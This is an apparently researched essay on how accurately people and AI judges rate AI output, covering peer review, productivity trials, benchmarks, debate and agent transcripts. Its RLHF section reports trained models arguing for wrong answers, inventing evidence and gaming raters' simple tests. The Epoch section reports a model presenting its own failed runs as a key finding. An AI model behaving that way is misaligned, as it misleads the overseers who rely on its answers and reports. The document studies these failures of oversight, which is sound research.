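A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of an answer influences their scores for separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues found signs of this when crowdworkers rated answers that a model had written for a different question. The crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though the instructions were to judge facts independently of the question. Raters will usually dislike the same off-topic answers, so they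 largely share this error.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers to the same question on a scale from 1 to 5. Three "halo pairs" had quite different content but matching form, including headings, bullet points and stock openings.

| Average rating | Overall similarity | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of form |
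|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs with low similarity of content | 2.13 | 2.62 | 2.72 |
| Three halo pairs | 2.42 | 2.08 | 3.92 |

Qiu and colleagues treat the higher overall ratings as directional evidence that form affects the general impression, and three pairs could hardly support more than that. The instructions also mentioned that visual presentation might affect the overall rating, so raters were not wrong to consider form. A halo effect should have raised the ratings for meaning, which people gave separately a day later, but those were lower than for ordinary pairs.

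The raters agreed much more about form (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61) than about meaning (0.33). Agreement on an overall score may therefore rise when raters rely on form, even as the score becomes a worse measure of meaning.

### Order effects

Some earlier studies found that an answer's position affects whether people or automated judges prefer it. The Compar:IA votes show no such effect. The model labelled A won 49.94% of 137,293 contests, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. This result is weaker evidence against position bias than the sample size suggests. Zilinskas and colleagues describe the even split as consistent with the way the dataset was balanced, so it may be of little use for judging the effect of screen position. Voters who favour opposite positions would also cancel each other out in the total.

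Randomising the order of answers keeps a chatbot's overall win rate accurate on average, even if every rater has the same order bias. Suppose a chatbot deserves to win 60% of the time, and whichever answer comes first gains ten percentage points. The chatbot will win 70% of contests when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, which averages to 60% if the order is random. Individual verdicts are still biased, so an evaluator who needs the right label for each pair should show the pair in both orders.

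### Rubrics, blinding and training

Rubrics direct raters' attention to specific qualities, but there is little evidence that they remove the preference for length. In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers also scored documents with detailed rubrics written by legal experts. The higher-quality document received the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, against 66.9% for direct comparisons. Rubric scoring took a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation, while a direct comparison took 1.9.

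That result may be unfair to rubrics, because the direct comparisons partly reflected raters' preference for long documents. If length accounted for two thirds of the comparisons' lead over 50%, the remaining third would give a win rate of about 56%, hardly better than the rubrics. Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths only for comparisons, so their experiment cannot show whether length also biases rubric scores.

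Asking raters a narrower question can change the result, even without a full rubric. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compared replies to 25 online requests for advice. When raters chose the best reply overall, human replies edited by a language model did best. The editing had lengthened those replies from an average of 113 words to 317. When raters considered long-term benefit, replies both written and edited by a language model came first. The researchers had no record of what later helped the people who asked, so the study doesn't show which question produced the better judgment.

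The experiment with abstracts suggests that hiding the author's identity prevents a label from affecting the rating. This fails if raters can guess the author from the style, but they often can't. In the advice study, raters marked replies that began as AI text as AI-written only about a quarter of the time. Blinding does not prevent bias from length or tone, which raters can still see.

Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, examples and trained raters would partly reduce halo effects, but they didn't test this. We can't assume that professional experience prevents bias. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had a median of ten years' practice, but their preference for the better documents disappeared when the documents' relative lengths were reversed.

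## Ratings compared with later outcomes and other measures

Experiments on length or tone can show that raters respond to the wrong features, but not how often they misjudge real work. The most direct way to find out is to compare their ratings with an outcome criterion, a later or independent fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the work. For example, biopsy results can show which of a chatbot's cancer diagnoses were right, regardless of how doctors rated them. This comparison can reveal even errors that every rater makes.

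Fuzzy tasks seldom have a clear fact to check ratings against. Someone has to carry out a research proposal to learn whether it was good, and the result also depends on luck and on how well that person works. A manager who chooses one proposal over another usually doesn't learn what the rejected one would have produced. Even when the work is finished, people may have to judge whether it succeeded.

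### Research ideas before and after execution

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 79 natural language processing researchers review ideas without knowing whether a colleague or an AI agent had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The reviewers agreed little about individual ideas. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in two and compared which ideas each half considered best and worst, the halves agreed 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

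For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Humans had written 19 of the ideas, and the AI agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had generated the other 24. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea within it. They could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote it up in a short paper. At $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, each idea cost about $2,700 before computing expenses, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

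Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project got four or five reviews.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas before | AI ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

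The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterwards. There is good evidence that the AI ideas' lead shrank, because their scores fell 1.0 to 1.8 points more than those of the human ideas, a significant difference on every measure. The evidence that the human ideas ended up ahead is weak. None of the final differences is significant when each idea counts once. Most become significant when all 181 reviews count separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about whether humans or AI produce better ideas.

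The AI ideas' lead in the first round was already statistically clear, and more reviewers would only have made it look more secure. The reviewers must therefore have shared some expectation that the finished projects did not meet, partly because they had to assume the experiments would work. One reviewer expected an AI idea for reducing social bias to lead to a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was "pretty hard to predict".

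Some AI proposals also required more work than anyone could complete in three months. One called for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation. Researchers made the same substitution for six AI ideas and no human ones. When Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

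Regression to the mean, the tendency of scores that were high by chance to fall on a second measurement, is an unlikely explanation. The researchers assigned ideas at random rather than by their first-round scores, so chance should not have raised one source's scores more than the other's.

The main weakness is that the second verdict is also a human rating. The novelty scores give some reason to distrust it. The AI ideas lost 1.05 points for novelty and the human ideas lost 0.01, although a failed experiment does not make an idea less original. Reviewers may have recognised earlier work more easily once they had a full paper, or poor results may have lowered their scores for everything (a halo effect). A stricter criterion would be whether each method beat a baseline, with both the baseline and the data chosen by the researchers in advance.

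The people working on human ideas spent an average of 113 hours, and those working on AI ideas spent 94. The shorter time could have made the AI papers weaker, although reviewers gave both groups' code the same average mark.

The study provides little evidence about the quality of ideas from current models, because all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models and the AI ones came from a model that is now more than two years old. It is more informative about reviewers, since first-round scores mostly correlated weakly with second-round scores, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. Noise in both sets of ratings would weaken the correlations even if reviewers had some foresight, but anyone who had used the first scores to choose projects would have gained little from them.

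### Conference decisions and citations

Conference reviewers' verdicts can be compared with other reviewers' verdicts and with what later happened to the papers. In 2014 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43 (26%). Committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 39%, so kappa is 0.33. About half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

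The conference repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports disagreement on 23% of papers. Again, a new set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

These experiments measure reliability. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the 2014 conference, assessed validity by comparing its reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Scores and citations were not correlated among accepted papers, but higher scores were associated with more citations among the rejected papers that they could trace to other venues. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

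The comparison makes reviewers look somewhat worse than they were, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. If scores and a suitable measure of citations followed normal distributions and had a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, the correlation would be only about 0.15 within the top quarter of papers and 0.22 within the rest. But a correlation of 0.15 should still have been detectable with roughly 400 accepted papers, so the narrow range of scores probably doesn't explain the whole result.

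Citations to the rejected papers are also hard to interpret. Their authors had time to improve them before publishing elsewhere, so the citations may be for a better version than the one reviewers read. Papers that never appeared anywhere have no citations to count. Even so, the pattern suggests that expert ratings are safer for screening out weak research plans than for choosing the best of several good ones.

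### Developers' estimates and timed work

Researchers can check programmers' opinions of how much time AI tools save by timing the programmers' work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this kind at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

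Before the trial, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts were also wrong. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning researchers 38%, so averaging many more opinions would not have produced the right answer.

A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it, and so gets no feedback that would correct the impression. Raters often lack such feedback too, although rating an AI system's output is different from judging one's own productivity, as the developers did.

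AI may no longer slow developers down. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported results from a follow-up begun in August 2025. Developers from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore likely to be missing, so even timed work can give a biased answer when people choose which tasks to submit. The newer data do not make the estimates from the first trial more accurate, because those estimates were about tools the developers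 had just used.

### Research decisions scored by results

TasteVal, the benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the compute of the best human attempts, avoids opinions by using tasks with a measurable result. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each model or expert 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 chip to reach the highest score on test data that they could not see. The benchmark has eight tasks, and 24 experts attempted them, at least two per task. The expert with the best final score set the standard for each task. The main measure is

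compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed

for the same score. If the expert finishes at a score that the model had reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

The numerator is 40 in this example because whoever finishes with the lower score is counted as having used the whole time budget. If the expert reached that score after 20 hours and then made no progress, the rule would still count 40 hours, and the model would get a multiplier of 2 even though both had been equally fast. The rule can also disadvantage a model when the expert finishes with the higher score.

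The same runs lead to quite different conclusions depending on the measure. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months. If only final scores count, regardless of compute, performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Measuring results removes the need to rate each research plan, but someone still has to decide which result matters.

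People also had to check that the scores were valid. An AI auditor looked for submissions that had broken the rules, most often by training on validation data, and the researchers confirmed each case by hand. They found no violations among the official submissions of the current leading models. The tasks suit this kind of scoring because they give quick feedback, which much research does not.

TasteVal tests the people and models that plan the experiments, so it can't show whether a panel would have recognised the better plans. Researchers could extend it by showing experts the first few experiments from two runs and asking which run finished with the higher score. The answers would directly measure the validity of expert ratings, at least for this type of research.

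*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its outcomes from work that AI agents have already done. When two attempts at the same programming or research task start out alike but then take different directions, and only one succeeds, the successful direction becomes the correct answer to a question. Other questions come from single attempts in which an agent abandoned one approach and succeeded with another. A model receives the work up to the decision point and has to choose a direction. The benchmark has 502 questions, and the best of 14 models answered 59.7% correctly.

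To check the labels, two reviewers each looked at 100 questions. They chose a direction, then read summaries of what had happened in both cases and judged which decision had been better. Of the 172 clear judgments they made after reading the summaries, 170 (98.8%) matched the label.

The reviewers' agreement with the labels is weak evidence that the labels identify better decisions. Each label records which direction succeeded, and the reviewers had just read that outcome, so they could match the label almost every time without knowing whether the choice was wise when the agent made it. The agreement rate also excludes 28 judgments without a clear preference; it is 85% when all 200 are counted. In addition, an earlier filter had kept only questions on which every AI judge agreed with the label after reading the full record, which removed most doubtful cases.

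Luck can make a label wrong even when everyone accepts it in hindsight. Suppose the better direction succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 40%. Among pairs of attempts in which exactly one succeeds, the better direction is the successful one in

0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 69%

of cases. The other 31% of labels favour the worse direction, and a reviewer who has seen the results may endorse all of them. Pan and colleagues try to keep only cases in which the decision clearly caused the result, which should lower this error rate. But judging what caused a result is also easier to do confidently than correctly once the result is known.

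The models' scores are consistent with the labels being partly due to luck. Average accuracy was 62.3% on questions where the work already done contained a decisive fact, and 21.0% on questions where the deciding evidence appeared only after substantial further work. Random guessing scores 25%, because a model must give the right answer with the options in both orders. Either the models lacked foresight on the second group, or nothing available at the time could have settled the question. The choices reviewers made before seeing the results are better evidence on this than their 98.8% agreement afterwards. Running each direction many times would be better still, because it would show which one succeeds more often.

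### Hand grades and benchmark scores

When no outcome is available, evaluators can compare human grades with another measure of the same systems. The research group Epoch AI has people grade AI models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. It also combines the results of many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the hand-graded tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two models roughly tie on the index.

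The percentages are shares of the rubric items that a human employee would have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye, who described the first round of tests in October, explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that a score of 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A grader has to understand the experiment to notice this error, and an automatic check that the report contained a key finding would have passed the report.

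The gap could be partly due to chance. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks in five areas, with one attempt per model on each task. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points and a 95% margin of about 17. On that assumption, and with a similar number of tasks in November, a 17-point gap is about as large as chance alone would be likely to produce.

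If the gap is real, both measures could still be sound, because one overall score can hide opposite strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee, Epoch) breaks the index down by field for two earlier models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. GPT-6 Astra made up the difference in other fields, including a record 170 in mathematics. Two models can therefore tie on the index and still differ on a set of tasks that includes coding and graphic design but little mathematics.

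Model rankings can also change with the selection of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite doing badly at software engineering. Fable 5.2's lead at Epoch is therefore weak evidence that it is better at professional work in general.

The hand grades deserve more weight for predicting which model would be more useful to Epoch. The people who set the standards know the subject and need the work done, which makes them close to "gold" assessors in the sense Thomas and colleagues use. Benchmark scores can also rise because developers train models for the benchmarks, as Hong and colleagues mention. The gap is therefore mainly evidence against using the index to choose a model for one organisation's open-ended work, and much weaker evidence against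 the index as a summary of the benchmarks it contains.

The hand grades may still contain a shared error. If Epoch's staff like a certain style of writing or chart, a model that produces it will score higher on many rubric items. That style may be part of the job at Epoch, but another employer might not care about it. A second human-graded test wouldn't necessarily rule this out. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers earlier models, evaluators judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of freelance projects, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Claude models may do better on both tests because their work is better, or because graders in both places like the same features.

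Epoch could measure something closer to an outcome by timing how long employees take to bring each output up to standard, without telling them which model produced it. If Fable 5.2's outputs took much less time to repair, the gap in grades would reflect a practical difference. If repair times were similar, the extra rubric items would matter less than the gap in grades implies.

### Limits of outcomes as criteria

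A weak correlation between ratings and outcomes can come from errors in either. If the errors are random and independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome)

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in single reviewers' scores was subjective. If a single score therefore has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75. If citations measure a paper's value with a reliability of 0.5, the correlation between that average and citations would be only 0.61, even if the reviewers' only errors were random.

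Errors can also make ratings look more accurate than they are. A fashionable topic may both please reviewers and attract citations, which raises the correlation between ratings and citations without showing that reviewers recognise good research. Acceptance at a leading conference also brings a paper more readers, so a high rating can partly cause the citations that seem to confirm it. To avoid this, researchers would need outcomes that the ratings did not influence, as in the study by Si and colleagues, where the first scores did not decide which ideas people carried out.

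Commercial outcomes have similar faults. A chatbot can gain subscribers because it is cheap, well advertised or flattering, even if its medical advice is wrong. Support tickets, which provided an outside check on the ratings of the AI interviewer Zara, do not capture errors that users never notice.

For serious but rare harms, outcomes may accumulate too slowly to be useful. Suppose a developer follows up 30,000 independent conversations and finds no case in which a chatbot's advice injured anyone. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. With a million such conversations a day, up to about 100 people a day could still be injured.

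## Experiments in which the system knows more than the rater

The outcomes of real work can take years to arrive. A faster test uses questions with verified answers and puts the raters at a disadvantage, such as having only a few minutes, no training in the subject, or no access to a document that the system has read. The experimenter counts how often the raters accept a wrong answer. One version is called sandwiching because the system's ability lies between that of the raters and that of the experts who check the raters' judgments.

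Suppose the system is right with probability s, and the raters accept a share t of its correct answers and a share f of its wrong ones. Then

raters' accuracy = s × t + (1 − s) × (1 − f)

A rater who accepts everything has t = f = 1 and an accuracy of s. If the system is right 75% of the time, this rater scores 75% without reading the answers. This will appear as an improvement in an experiment that only compares raters before and after they see the system's answers, so f is the more informative number.

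### Training on human feedback

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Wen and colleagues did this with two small open models. For each task, raters judged answers the models gave to 250 questions before and after the training, without knowing which version had written each answer.

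In the reading task, 35 raters saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read. The gold labels came from three to five people with no time limit. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests of their own. A program counted as correct if it passed the full set of tests, 34 on average.

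| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, raters accepted about 60% more wrong answers in both cases. The models' accuracy hardly improved.

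The raters did not become careless. Those judging the reading model used the full three minutes for both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. A larger panel would probably not have helped, because error rates rose for over 70% of the reading raters and nine of the ten programmers. With the reward model made for the task, the reading raters' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

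After training, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the three to five tests raters typically wrote but failed the full set. Wen and colleagues had rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

### Faults in the training set-up

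Chandna, Fluri and Carroll meant to build on this work but found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). During training, the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, it classified about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

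A model trained this way can learn to argue well but has almost no way to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the faults and reran the reading task that used the general reward model. Both models received the full story, and Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, replaced Llama 2. The model also reasoned in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

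Several things changed at once, so the cause of the gain is not entirely clear. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy was barely above chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline must have depended partly on the older model or the way it answered.

The reanalysis badly weakens the claim that ordinary training produces this effect, since a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it has no way to answer. Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had deliberately limited the information because real raters can't check long documents either, but the original paper does not mention this.

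The reanalysis does not change the human results. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with raters, so nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. If raters still accepted 65% of those wrong answers, the mistakes that got past them would fall from about 33% of all answers to 18%, but only because the model made fewer mistakes, not because its mistakes were less convincing.

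They did not rerun the programming experiment either, in which the cuts affected roughly a third of the problem descriptions and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They also accept that optimising a model for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

The human part of the study is still useful as evidence about raters. The raters had the whole passage, although the model did not, and they accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers that came with a polished argument. The study is no longer good evidence of how often normal training leads to such arguments.

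### When the answer key is wrong

All these experiments depend on a correct answer key. As systems improve, a growing share of their disagreements with the key will come from mistakes in the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web.

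At first, Chandra and colleagues marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. On closer examination, they and the specialists found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's in every case. The paper does not give the number of these cases, but if there were four, grading by the original solutions would have given Astra five errors instead of one.

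The specialists did not have to rely on the model, because a physicist can check a calculation line by line and find the mistake. The answers were also hard-to-guess numbers, so the model is unlikely to have matched the corrected solutions by luck. But if evaluators recheck only the answers that a model appears to have got wrong, its score can only go up. They will also miss errors that the model and the answer key share, for instance because both rely on the same faulty formula in a published paper. Rechecking a random sample of the answers marked correct would help to find these errors.

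The answer key for a fuzzy task cannot be corrected this way. When a model disagrees with the safety researchers who labelled TASTE about which proposal is better, there is no calculation to check. Chandra and colleagues write that AI agents seem to have poor taste in physics problems and dwell on details that people find uninteresting, though they say they cannot quantify this impression.

### AI-written peer reviews

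In a Harvard working paper, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), former journal editors preferred AI-written reviews of research papers to reviews by well-paid experts. The human reviews came from a service, developed at the institute King directs, that pays outside experts to comment on a manuscript before its author submits it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same 124 manuscripts.

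Another AI model, GPT-5.5, made most of the comparisons and ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the criterion. Three former editors made far fewer. According to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), each editor judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing which review was which, and they favoured the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. Their 30 judgments concern only ten manuscripts. Even if the AI review had won on all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate would extend down to 69%.

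The editors' preference shows which review they would rather receive. This is useful if the purpose is to help authors revise, since editors have seen many reviews and what authors do with them, but it does not show that the criticisms are correct. An editor who is not an expert on a manuscript's exact subject may be unable to tell a deep objection from a plausible mistake, and may like a review for its length or organisation.

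The AI judge had a similar problem in the main comparison, because it saw the two reviews but not the manuscript. In a later check that included the manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. Dolan also reports that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The error rate measures quality more directly than a preference does, because someone can check a claim about a manuscript against the text.

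*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a less favourable pattern when 45 scientists assessed the separate criticisms in reviews of 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI reviewers raised significant issues at a higher rate than the best human reviewer of a paper, but their points were less often correct. The scientists also judged GPT-5.2's whole review at least as good as the top-rated human's on nearly half of the papers. An overall preference can therefore hide a trade-off between importance and accuracy. The Harvard study used a newer model, so both results may be right.

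Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, calls the Harvard result a "limited demonstration" that AI can do the reviewers' job of improving papers. Turner thinks deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor. A stronger test would be to plant known errors in manuscripts and count how many each reviewer finds. Researchers could also randomly give each author either the human or the AI review and compare the revised papers.

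### Questioning the system

Raters who know too little to judge an answer can get help from an AI, possibly the same one that wrote the answer. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In the same year, Saunders and colleagues studied models that criticise their own output. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), they found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Better critiques may therefore only offset the greater difficulty of finding mistakes.

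*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examined Bowman and colleagues' data. On factual questions, people with access to the model were less likely to be right if their conversation with it went beyond one turn. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of access came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. This strategy works as long as people know things the model does not, but it does not involve checking the model's reasoning.

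In their own experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its original answer was right on three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have reached 75% by accepting all its original answers.

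The published counts imply that people were right on about 82% of the questions the model had answered correctly and 38% of those it had answered wrongly, so t is 0.82 and f is 0.62 in the formula above. If these rates stayed the same with a system that was right 95% of the time, the raters' accuracy would be 80%, 15 points lower than if they accepted every answer.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's original answer than the other half did and were more often right when that answer was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Across all questions, this group scored 73% and the other 69%, which is not a clear difference. The chance of a bonus for good questioning had no clear effect.

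In 72 cases, people gave the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. The model supported the right answer at some point in 20 of these conversations. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by approaching the question in different ways. Raters can sometimes reach the right answer by questioning a system that is wrong, but here they did so in only about one case in five.

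Extra research can also reinforce a mistake. In a second study, people read long answers by GPT-4 and could check them online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. The hope is that each side will expose the other's false claims. Earlier results were mixed, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, debates did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate. The judges agreed with them more, but the consultants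 were arguing for the wrong answer half the time.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people across five set-ups, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. Each person judged one question about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life. About half started with a false general belief about the topic.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
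|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Accuracy rose by 16 points after a debate, which is statistically significant, but people were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with two options. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 68% for final accuracy. Because that interval includes 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, the result is good evidence that debate moved people away from mistaken beliefs but weak evidence that it made them reliable judges. The final gap between debate and consultancy is nine points, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

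Voting gave the best results, presumably because some of the judges' errors were independent. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which were just over a quarter of the total. This is consistent with the finding that online research raised confidence in wrong answers, because that confidence can rise and still be lower than confidence in right answers.

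AI help can also make raters' errors less independent. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* warns that two reviewers who read the same AI assessment may copy the same mistakes and miss the same problems. It proposes giving the assessment to only one of them. For the same reason, agreement between two raters is weaker evidence that they are right if both had the same AI assistant.

### Long agent transcripts

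An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and the rater has to judge the run from a transcript. Raters agree well about how a run ended but much less about what went wrong. *LPS-Bench* (2026) and *ATBench* (2026) tested safety judgments. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had people judge whether agents had completed tasks on computers and phones, and *LongRCA Bench* (2026) had them look for the causes of failures.

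| Question | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Was the run safe, unsafe or a technical failure? | *LPS-Bench* | 97% |
| Did the agent complete the computer task? | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | 89–99% |
| Did the agent complete the phone task? | *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | 88% |
| Where did the risk come from? | *ATBench* | 85% (with audited labels) |
| Which role in the system was responsible? | *LongRCA Bench* | 66% |
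| Which step caused the failure? | *LongRCA Bench* | 40% |

Chance does not explain the high agreement on task completion. Kappa was 0.77 to 0.88 for the computer tasks, and the mix of successes and failures on the phone tasks implies a kappa of about 0.77. Raters can often tell whether a task was completed by looking at the final state, such as whether the file is in the right folder, without understanding each step. On *ATBench*, where raters also had to say how the agent had failed, one rater matched the audited label on 70% of runs and another on 60%.

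Finding the cause of a failure is harder. In *LongRCA Bench*, 22 computer-science students worked through failed runs with the help of AI-written summaries. When two of them labelled the same run, their answers were within five steps of each other half the time and more than 20 steps apart 38% of the time. Some of this disagreement may arise because a cause is hard to define. If an agent misreads a file at step 12 and deletes the wrong folder at step 40, either step could reasonably be called the cause.

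*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compared such labels with estimates of the agent's chance of success at each point in a run. A reader with a background in software engineering went through 40 runs, 30 of which had failed, without knowing the outcomes. The reader mostly avoided blaming steps in the successful runs. In the failed runs, most of the steps the reader marked came after the chance of success had fallen, or had no effect on it. The AI judges made the same kind of error. The comparison suggests that people notice a failure when it becomes visible rather than when it begins, though one reader is very little evidence.

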